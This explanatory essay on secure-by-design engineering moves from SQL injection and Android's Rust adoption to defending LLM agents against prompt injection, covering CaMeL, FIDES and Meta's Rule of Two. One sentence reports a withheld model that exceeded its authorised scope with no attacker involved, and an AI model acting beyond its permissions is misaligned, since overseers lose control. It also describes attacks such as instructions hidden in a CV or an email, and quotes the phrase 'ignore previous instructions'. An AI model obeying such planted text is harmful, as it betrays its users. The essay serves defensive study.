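SQL is the language that most programs use to ask a database for information. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by typing their name. A programmer might write code that pastes the name into a command, so that if Alice types her name, the database receives

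```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Alice'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. But a customer can type a quotation mark too. If someone enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name, the database receives

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The second quotation mark now ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of what the attacker typed as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every order, and the attacker sees them all. This attack is called SQL injection. If the database permits it, an attacker may also be able to change or delete records with other inputs.

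The flaw that makes the website insecure also makes it unreliable, even without an attacker. When a customer called O'Brien enters their name, the apostrophe becomes a stray quotation mark in the database command, and the database reports an error.

An add-on remedy is to look for dangerous characters in whatever customers type and neutralise them. This can work, but programmers have to do it correctly everywhere. Suppose a large program builds commands in 1,000 places, and programmers get each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

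$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

An attacker needs only one mistake, and can search for it.

A parameterised query removes the problem by sending the command and the data separately. The program first sends the database a template with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database interprets this command before the program supplies a name, so it can only compare that name with the names in its records. A search for O'Brien returns his orders. The attacker's input, `x' OR 'a'='a`, is also treated as a name, so it returns nothing unless a customer has exactly that name.

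Programmers can still forget to use parameterised queries, so a thorough team also makes the unsafe method unavailable, for example with a library that rejects pasted-together commands. Even then, the design removes only this class of flaw. A website that lets Alice look up Bob's orders by typing "Bob" has a serious security problem that parameterised queries don't fix. The remedy also depends on telling commands from data, which is much harder with prompt injection because a language model reads both as one stream of text.

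### What happened when Android changed languages

Android, Google's operating system for phones, provides the best evidence that removing a class of flaw works on a large scale. Much of it is written in C and C++, which require programmers to manage memory themselves. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and then copies in 200, it overwrites whatever is stored next, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters may be able to take control. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, called memory-safety flaws, either by rejecting the code before it can run or by stopping the program when the mistake occurs.

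Around 2019, the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code while leaving most of the old code alone. Google reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% in 2025. It was published before the year ended, but the figure was unlikely to change much because Android usually allows 90 days for preparing patches.

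A share can fall simply because other flaws become more numerous, so the counts matter as well. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024. Dividing the counts by the shares gives rough totals:

| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% |
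| All flaws (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other flaws (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory-safety flaws fell by 84%, and the total roughly halved. Other flaws increased by more than half, perhaps because there was more code. The 2024 figure was an extrapolation from 27 flaws by September, and a year later The Hacker News (2025) put it at under 50, but this makes little difference overall. The fall in the total probably understates the improvement because, according to Google, memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

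It may seem odd that the number fell so fast when most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If the average flaw survives for $\lambda$ years, and nobody adds new ones, the fraction remaining after $t$ years is about

$$e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the flaws remain, so new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a separate study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4. On either estimate, a team that has time to write 10,000 lines in Rust will prevent several times as many flaws by using Rust for new features as by rewriting five-year-old code. In the simulation, the number of flaws fell even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

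The change of language may not explain the whole fall. Google was also hardening its older code, and says this might be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. The figures count only flaws that people found and reported, so they depend on how hard people looked. Reports were unusually numerous in 2023, and the count rose slightly that year. There was also no version of Android that kept using C++ to compare against. Still, another cause is unlikely to have reduced memory-safety flaws so sharply while other flaws increased. Memory-safety flaws as a share of all flaws have also closely followed the language of new code from year to year, and the share is far below the 70% that Google gives as the industry norm.

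Vander Stoep claims that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than Android's C and C++. The claim is based on about 5 million lines of Rust and one flaw, which the team fixed before release. This gives a rate of 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If flaws occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of flaws extends to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate in C and C++. The age of the code is a better reason for caution, because much of the Rust is new and people may not have found all its flaws yet.

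The flaw that nearly got through was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow some operations that Rust otherwise forbids, usually because programmers need to control hardware or connect to older code. Android's memory allocator had placed protected areas around the memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program instead of letting an attacker in. Google therefore keeps its layered protections even for code written in a memory-safe language.

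Rust also seems to have made Android's development faster and more reliable. Engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by largely overlapping groups of engineers, although teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. Earlier protections usually slowed the software down or took up engineers' time. If these results hold up, the conflict between security and performance came partly from adding protection to unsafe code.

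### Development lifecycles and public campaigns

A choice of programming language deals with one class of flaw, but companies have also tried to prevent flaws more generally by building security into every stage of development. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle is the best-known example. In January 2002, after a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company later made the lifecycle mandatory. Under it, developers train in security, write down requirements, work out who might attack the product and how, avoid functions known to be dangerous, test with hostile inputs, and pass a final security review before release. They also prepare for the flaws they have missed.

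Microsoft reported fewer vulnerabilities in product versions made under the lifecycle than in earlier ones. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a new version of Windows differs from the old one in many ways, and researchers may not search both equally hard. The lifecycle also combines many measures, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which of them worked. Android's figures are more informative because they separate the type of flaw the change should affect from other flaws.

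Governments have also promoted secure by design. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a campaign for it in 2023 with partners abroad. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists the campaign's priorities: software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, be very open about their products' weaknesses, and make security a concern of senior management. These priorities are mostly about incentives. A company that sells insecure software often loses little when its customers are hacked, so it may underinvest in prevention even when prevention would cost society little.

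In 2024, CISA also introduced a voluntary pledge with seven goals, including reducing default passwords and whole classes of vulnerability. Companies that signed it promised to work towards measurable progress within a year, but they could largely choose what to measure, which makes the pledge's effect hard to judge. Companies that already cared about security were also probably more likely to sign, so even if their products improved more than others, the pledge might not be the reason.

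### Giving a code generator the requirements

Experiments are easier when an AI system writes the code, because researchers can give it the same task with and without security requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 programming tasks from the public benchmark DualGauge. In one condition, the model received only the task. In the other, it first called a tool that returned general requirements for that kind of task, such as checking all external input. The requirements contained no code and no information about the tests.

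The model passed 345 of 371 security tests (93.0%), up from 287 (77.4%). It passed every security test on 46 tasks, up from 26. It also passed all nine tests for log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records, after previously passing none. This suggests that the model could often write secure code but didn't detect that the task called for it.

*AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) repeats these results as evidence for the catalogue behind the requirements. It sorts the security work of building an application into ten domains and 259 elements. For a given change to a program, it lists what must be true, how to achieve it, and what evidence to keep. Farinha compared it with 31 standards, laws and lists of weaknesses, ten of them about AI, and did not need to add a domain. He cautions that meeting every applicable objective does not by itself make an application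 secure.

Security improved, but the number of tasks that passed all their functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The measure Farinha chose in advance, the number of tasks that passed all their functional and security tests, rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.109$). On BaxBench, a second benchmark that runs real attacks on 28 complete applications, the requirements raised the share of working applications that withstood every attack from 65% to 86%. But fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

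Some of the functional failures were arguably due to flaws in the tests. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, and failed because the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. The tests can also miss an improvement. When the task was to calculate Fibonacci numbers, the code written with the requirements rejected unreasonably large inputs, while the other version ran until the benchmark stopped it after 60 seconds. Both received full marks. However, the password rule might also annoy real customers, and some failures were ordinary programming errors.

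The results need independent confirmation. Farinha wrote the manual that the requirements come from, ran each task only once per condition, and relied on another language model to judge the DualGauge tests. The experiment also compared only having security requirements with not having them, and did not test whether it matters when the model receives them. Testing that would require another condition, in which the model receives the requirements only after writing the code and is then asked to repair it.

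### Do late fixes really cost more?

The usual argument for dealing with security early is that a flaw costs many times more to fix later. The AI guidelines from the NCSC and its partners use a version of this argument when they say that secure design will prevent costly redesigns. The idea is plausible, since a sentence in a plan may be easy to change until hundreds of lines of code depend on it. Software engineers have repeated it since the 1970s, often with a chart showing the cost rising a hundredfold.

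In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that software problems become harder to fix the longer they are left, and found little. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related work. They found nine sources based on real projects, but several were decades old, and other researchers could no longer check most of the data. One frequently repeated comparison listed nine works as studies of the cost of delay, but only Boehm's book had data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples.

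They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded the phase in which each defect was introduced, the phase in which it was removed, and how long the work took. For defects introduced while writing code, the median time to fix was 10 minutes in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, when users try the product. For defects in the requirements, the median was 13 minutes at the first review and 24 in system testing. Most differences between phases were too small to distinguish from chance. The only clear exception was defects introduced in planning, which took three times as long to fix in early testing as in the first review.

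This is good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about security. The records stop before the customer receives the software, whereas the expensive security flaws are mainly those that attackers find afterwards. The projects were also fairly small, typically six people working for two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. Teams that choose such a method may be better than most at making late changes. Menzies and colleagues also did not separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the defects were in documentation.

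Developers' time is also the wrong measure for many security flaws. A flaw might take a programmer 15 minutes to correct at any stage, but if the correction comes after a break-in, data has already been stolen, the developer has to issue an emergency update, and users have to spend time installing it. The best economic argument for early security is therefore that early fixes prevent harm to users, which would be true even if late fixes took no longer.

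Android's experience also complicates the case against add-on security. Android phones had been on sale for over ten years when the team began to favour memory-safe languages, and the change still worked without a complete rewrite. A company can evidently adopt secure design late in a product's life. The add-on approach that worked badly was letting programmers keep producing the same flaws while other people tried to catch them afterwards.

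Security is probably harder to add late when more of the system has to change. Google could write new parts of Android in Rust because they could work alongside the old parts. A reference monitor is harder to add because any existing program may rely on accessing files directly. Microsoft built one into Windows NT but not into Windows 95 or 98. It eventually moved home users to the NT line instead of repairing the older one, for security and several other reasons. Menzies and colleagues allow that mistakes in basic architecture may still be too expensive to correct late, even if most other mistakes are not.

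## Can AI systems be made secure by design?

A language model has nothing like a parameterised query, so developers cannot remove prompt injection from it the way they can remove SQL injection from a website. They can, however, put ordinary software around the model to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

A recruiter might ask a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and a candidate might hide an instruction in the CV for the model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses this example to explain why people confuse prompt injection with SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote the article in December 2025 after noticing that many website security specialists misunderstood prompt injection.

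In a database, running a command and comparing a name with stored names are different operations. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. The recruiter's question and the candidate's CV are both just earlier tokens. Developers can put markers around the different parts, but the model has only learned to take the markers into account, and persuasive text elsewhere may outweigh them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) contrasts this with computer processors. A processor looks up whether it may run part of memory as a program, instead of inferring this from the contents, and the permission is stored where the contents cannot alter it.

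Bhattarai and Vu sketch a proof that training alone cannot fix this. If a model can judge where text came from only by reading the text, then some untrusted text will have a probability above zero of passing for a trusted instruction. The proof doesn't show that this probability is large. A model that picks its words at random from its predictions gives almost any output some probability, so the theorem would hold even if only one attack in a trillion succeeded. The practical risk depends on how far an attacker can raise the probability, and the competitions described earlier suggest that attackers can often raise it quite far.

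Models are also hard to repair after someone finds a successful attack. A programmer who finds the line of code that pastes a customer's name into a command can correct it and be sure the flaw is fixed. But a model's response to hidden text in a CV depends on billions of weights. The developer can train the model on examples of the attack, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting guarantee is only statistical and depends on what the model reads. David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly.

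Reminding an agent of the user's request doesn't help much either. *CapLite* (2026) reports tests on an agent built from a small language model. Attacks succeeded in 1,258 of 7,432 attempts (16.9%) when the agent had no defence, and in 969 (13.0%) when the software kept repeating the request. Repeating it also made the agent process about two and a half times as many tokens.

Even a perfect separation of instructions and data would cause problems, because agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task. For example, an agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give another example, in which a user asks for a summary of a reported software fault, and the agent discovers that the fault depends on a second one and summarises both. Nobody asked for the second summary, but the user would probably be pleased to have it.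 The separation also would not stop every attack, because an agent may copy misleading examples in a tool's description without obeying any instruction.

David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a "confused deputy" is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks developers can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. A language model may be a bad choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

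He also fears a repeat of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had defences. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software as quickly as websites adopted SQL.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The alternative is to assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early version with two models, one that could act and one that could read untrusted text. Debenedetti and co-authors (2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

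Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the address that Julia gives in her latest email. The first model, the planner, sees only this request. It writes a short program, which might look like this (the function names are invented):

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Julia")
address = ask_reader("What address does she give?", email)
minutes = find_file("Minutes, Tuesday")
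send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

The planner has now finished, and neither model has read the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.

On the first line, the interpreter fetches the email and attaches labels to it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. On the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the other model, the reader, which has no tools. Suppose the email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The reader may follow this instruction, but it cannot forward anything or send new instructions to the planner, so the worst it can do is return the wrong address.

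On the third line, the interpreter finds the minutes and labels them too. Before it runs the last line, it calls a policy, a small function in ordinary code that checks the proposed action, its values and their labels, then allows or denies the action. The address came from an email, so a cautious policy would not let the assistant send a private document there automatically. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can either block such an action or ask the user to confirm it.

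*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses a similar task in a small programming language designed for proving such properties. The agent sends the correct message, and the hidden instructions cannot change its subject or body. The recipient's address remains marked as untrusted because the reader extracted it from an untrusted email.

The planner's program resembles the template in a parameterised query. An attacker can affect the values that fill gaps in the program but cannot add a line to it. CaMeL therefore restores the separation of commands and data by enforcing it in the interpreter instead of the model. As with parameterised queries, this separation does not replace rules about who may see what. An attacker who supplies a false address can still receive the minutes if the policy is too permissive.

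The labels cannot show whether the address is correct. Julia's real address came from the same email and has the same label, so a policy strict enough to stop the attack will also interrupt the legitimate request.

### What CaMeL costs

In an independent test, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter. The test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while reading material that may contain attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness on the same benchmark as "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper also considers groups of agents that message each other, where an attack planted in one agent's database might spread to the next.

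A less obvious drawback is that the plan is fixed before the agent has read anything. This works for sending the minutes, but a request to deal with whatever Julia needs would be much harder, because what the agent should do depends on the email. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as sacrificing some interactivity. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that recommends deliberately giving up generality by using designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Kim and colleagues find the same trade-off in each of seven aspects of an agent's design, including its tools, its memory and whether a developer or the model decides the order of its actions.

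CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a refusal may come halfway through a task. An assistant might cancel a user's flight and then be blocked from booking the replacement. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying the whole plan before it starts, which would reduce this danger.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets an agent revise its plan as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for how secret it is. If a model reads several documents, its answer might contain information from any of them, so FIDES has to combine their labels. One untrusted document makes the answer untrusted. If $R_i$ is the set of people who may read document $i$, then the people who may read the answer are

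$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n.$$

For example, if Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, then only Bob may read an answer based on both.

Labels become useless if an agent reads too much. After it has read many documents, everything it writes might be labeled as untrusted and off-limits to almost everyone, even if most of it depends on a single harmless document. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion, and say that nobody yet knows how to track more precisely which inputs influenced a model's answer. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in variables and showing the planner only the variables' names.

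Costa and colleagues show how this works with example requests. If the user wants three emails copied into a chat message, the planner can pass them on without reading them. If the user wants a summary, a second model without tools can read the emails and write one, which also stays hidden from the planner. In both cases, the emails cannot affect which action the planner chooses.

The third request, to create a calendar entry if any of the emails contains a meeting request, is harder because the planner has to learn something about the emails. FIDES has the second model answer only yes or no, and shows the planner that answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer, and so cause or prevent a calendar entry, but cannot use it to give the planner a new instruction. The answer is still untrusted data, so Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy for such answers, which they consider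 unlikely to carry an attack.

In tests on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid untrusted text but did not check actions, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a simple defence that removed unnecessary tools. With the checks turned on, no attack succeeded. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but reduced its usefulness more. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

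| Simulated setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average (calculated) | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It averaged only about 61% even without its checks, so the checks did not cause most of this loss. GPT-4o had trouble using variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8% to 16%. Newer models would probably do better still, but many banking and Slack tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do, and better planning cannot remove that need.

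Security made FIDES more consistent. Its average task completion rate stayed at about 50% under attack, whereas the undefended agent's fell from 84% to 72%. The undefended agent still completed more tasks, but it sometimes carried out the attacker's instructions as well.

The figure of zero successful attacks excludes three that AgentDojo counted against FIDES with checks, which the researchers examined by hand and discounted. Across all the agents, the discounted attacks included some that the policy had blocked, some that it permitted, and some that altered text without changing the agent's actions. The researchers also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company labelling its own data would not know in advance which data attackers will use. The experiment therefore shows that FIDES enforces its rules when the labels are right, but it does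 not show that users are safe.

### Limiting which powers an agent combines

Some developers will not want to track every value that an agent handles. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a cruder approach that needs no labels. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three powers in one session:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
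- accessing sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

Suppose a spam email tells an assistant to collect private messages and send them to the attacker. The attack needs all three powers, because the assistant must read the attacker's email, access private data, and send messages. Meta's developers could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to approve each message to a new recipient. If a task needs all three powers, someone has to supervise it. An agent's powers may also change during a task. For example, it could research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

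David C recommends a related rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from another person, its privileges should drop to that person's. You would not let a stranger use your email account, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to use your account either.

These rules are easier to apply than FIDES because a designer can often check them with a list of the agent's tools, but they are also less precise. FIDES can let an agent read a stranger's email and then send a message if the email did not influence the choice to send it, while the Rule of Two depends only on which powers the agent has. The Rule of Two can also be too lenient, since "trusted senders" may include a friend whose account someone has hacked.

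Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a person may approve a dangerous action without reading the request. Some useful agents work in the background, where constant requests for approval would defeat their purpose.

### Is alignment a different problem?

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that aligning a model and securing it are separate problems and that solving one would not solve the other. They distinguish alignment, which concerns what a model tries to do, from "authorisation security", which concerns what the system allows it to do.

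One proposed architecture combines several of the ideas above. The model may only suggest actions from a fixed list, and a checker that contains no language model decides whether to carry them out. Labels on information restrict where it may go, and the part of the system that reads untrusted documents cannot use powerful tools. This is essentially Anderson's reference monitor with a language model as the untrusted program. If hidden text in a scientific paper causes the model to suggest emailing someone the user's secret login key, the checker blocks the email because the key is labelled confidential.

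A model that is aligned with its user's interests may still follow a forged instruction because it cannot verify who wrote it. Perfectly enforced permissions also leave some harms possible, since a user who is allowed to send email can still have the model write something cruel. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limitation, and say that their boundaries are necessary for authorisation security but do not ensure overall safety.

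Security and alignment seem to reinforce each other, though Bhattarai and Vu call them "orthogonal". Permissions also restrain a model that is not well aligned. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authorised scope with no attacker involved, and a checker outside the model could have blocked some of those actions. Better alignment also helps security, because a model that responds cautiously to strange requests will attempt fewer forbidden actions and misuse its permitted ones less often.

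The claim that only deterministic enforcement can provide authorisation security is more convincing the more security someone wants. It is convincing for an agent with access to a laboratory's credentials, where one failure could be disastrous, but less so for an assistant that arranges lunch.

Bhattarai and Vu propose three tests for their design but report no results. To pass, the system should never carry out a forbidden action, should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, and should reduce task success by less than 10%. With GPT-4o, FIDES met the first standard on AgentDojo but not the third, because its success rate was about 40% lower than the undefended agent's.

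### Who writes the rules?

The rules for a reference monitor are harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent may get a new job every few minutes. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should not be able to do anything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment.

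The user is the only person who knows what the task is, but may know nothing about security. A language model could write the rules, but they might be wrong for the same reasons the agent might be, especially if the model has read untrusted text. Clearing the agent's memory before writing new rules avoids this, but the agent then forgets everything useful it learned from the first task. Progent, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, accepts rules written by people or by models. In one evaluation it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2%, so it does not guarantee security.

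Companies face the same difficulty with employees' accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without showing which actions someone has authorised. A company therefore also has to check who the agent is acting for and whether the action is part of its task.

Rules also have to be written in terms of meaningful actions. A rule about sending email is easy to write if the agent has a tool called "send email", but some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. A rule against clicking a certain point on the screen would be useless as soon as the button there moved. For agents that use a web browser, a system called ceLLMate checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show whether a click will post a comment or delete a file.

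Even well-written rules allow or block an action based on its type, labels and destination. They usually cannot detect whether the content is true, fair or harmful. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tricks the second model into writing an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver without breaking its basic rule. FIDES would probably also allow the competition attack in which an assistant left an urgent message out of its summary. A stricter rule could require trusted content as well as trusted instructions, but then the agent could not pass on a summary of ordinary email.

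Of the six properties that the NCSC and its partners list, this kind of design helps privacy most, because labels can directly control where personal data goes. It also helps safety considerably when the harm comes from a forbidden action. It does little for fairness, since a system may make a biased recommendation using only trusted data and permitted tools.

### What a security proof would assume

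Cryptographers can prove that a system is secure if a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for an attacker to solve. Engineers of other systems typically assume that some small part, such as the processor's memory protection, works correctly and that attackers cannot tamper with it. Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for AI agents. It would be unreasonable to assume that the model always follows its rules, because models are known to break them.

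CaMeL and FIDES partly avoid this problem by making assumptions about the software around the model. Bhattarai and Vu, for example, prove that if their checker is correct, contains no language model and examines every action, then nothing the model writes can make the system carry out an action the checker denies. This is true almost by definition, but it is useful because a small checker is much easier to verify than a model. None of this proves that the rules and labels describe what people actually want.

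*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a more exact definition of what a defence should achieve. Forbidding all leaks would be too strict, because an assistant that answers a meeting invitation has to reveal something about its user's calendar. The paper instead compares the real agent with a reference agent whose disclosures are considered acceptable. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible versions of the user's private data. The real agent is secure if an attacker can use a prompt injection to tell $d_1$ from $d_2$ only if the attacker could also tell them apart by interacting with the reference agent. For example, the reply to the invitation may distinguish versions that differ only in whether the user is free on Friday, but not versions that differ only in the user's password.

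Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, set themselves a more ambitious goal. They define one game in which an AI system must behave as expected without an attacker, and another in which an attacker with stated powers tries to make it misbehave. A condition $\phi$ determines whether an answer is acceptable, and it can combine separate conditions for helpfulness and harmlessness:

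$$\phi = \phi_1 \wedge \phi_2.$$

This is a tidy way to treat safety and security together, and Villa and colleagues prove that designers can work on the parts separately and then combine them. But someone still has to define $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. For example, if a user asks which meeting is next, the answer "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless.

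They also argue that a model cannot be fully useful while keeping its training data secret from its users, and recommend leaving private data out of the training set or restricting who may use the model. Leaving the data out is secure by design in the original sense, because a model cannot reveal a medical record it was not trained on.

Cryptography also gives a reason to doubt Bhattarai and Vu's claim that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". An attacker could always guess a secret key, so cryptographers call a system secure if the attacker's chance of success is negligible. A model that obeyed an attacker equally rarely would be good enough for almost any purpose. But nobody can prove that a model's failure rate is that low, or even measure it convincingly, when attackers keep inventing new inputs.

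### Putting it off

A company in a hurry may release an agent with broad permissions and plan to restrict them later. Software engineers call the extra work such shortcuts create later technical debt. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of debt in AI systems, with causes ranging from poor data to inadequate testing. It linked these debts to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities.

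Many of the debts stay hidden until performance deteriorates or something fails. Tukur and colleagues argue that this problem is worse in AI than in other software, because models and data keep changing and failures are hard to trace to their causes. They also found that researchers mostly study safety debts and security debts separately, even though a security breach can cause unsafe behaviour and attackers can exploit a weak safety mechanism.

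This suggests that postponement is risky but does not show how much harm it causes. Tukur and colleagues classify debts and collect 34 recommendations for dealing with them, but they do not compare companies that acted early with companies that waited. A long list of possible debts could also make the problem look worse than it is, since some may be trivial in a particular system.

A company could add protection like CaMeL or FIDES to a model that is already years old, because neither design requires training a new model. Costa and colleagues added labels to AgentDojo by wrapping extra code around its existing tools. The agent built on the model is harder to change, because the company has to find every tool and data source the agent uses and decide how to label it.

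One of the debts in the review is undeclared consumers, which are other programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. If a payment system has been using an agent's summaries and nobody recorded this, an engineer who adds labels to the agent may protect its email and calendar but leave the path to the payment system unlabelled.

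## How much does defence in depth add when layers fail together?

An engineer who leaves the path to a payment system unlabelled may hope that another safeguard will catch whatever gets through. This is the idea behind defence in depth, which people usually picture as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only if holes in all the slices line up.

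Defence in depth is common wherever failures are dangerous. Nuclear power stations, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth when describing how they make AI safe.

The arithmetic looks wonderful. If five layers each miss 1% of attacks, and they fail independently, then the fraction of attacks that gets past all five is

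$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. Nobody knows how to build a single safeguard that good. Dung and Mai get the same figure from ten mediocre layers that each fail 10% of the time. But they also point out that if the ten layers always fail in the same conditions, the whole stack still fails 10% of the time, and nine of the layers add nothing. Real safeguards are somewhere between these extremes, and the benefit of adding layers depends heavily on where.

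### Measuring shared failure

One measure of how far two layers fail together is the phi coefficient, $\phi$. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, in this case whether each layer failed on a given input. It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. It equals 1 only if they fail on exactly the same inputs. If the layers fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail is

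$$p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, this gives:

| $\phi$ | Attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two layers fail independently, the second might stop 90% of the attacks that get past the first. If their failures have a correlation of 0.75, the same layer stops less than a quarter of them.

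Designers sometimes allow for correlation with a rule of thumb. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, first multiplies the layers' failure rates and then adjusts the result:

$$P_{\text{correlated}} = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho} \times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}.$$

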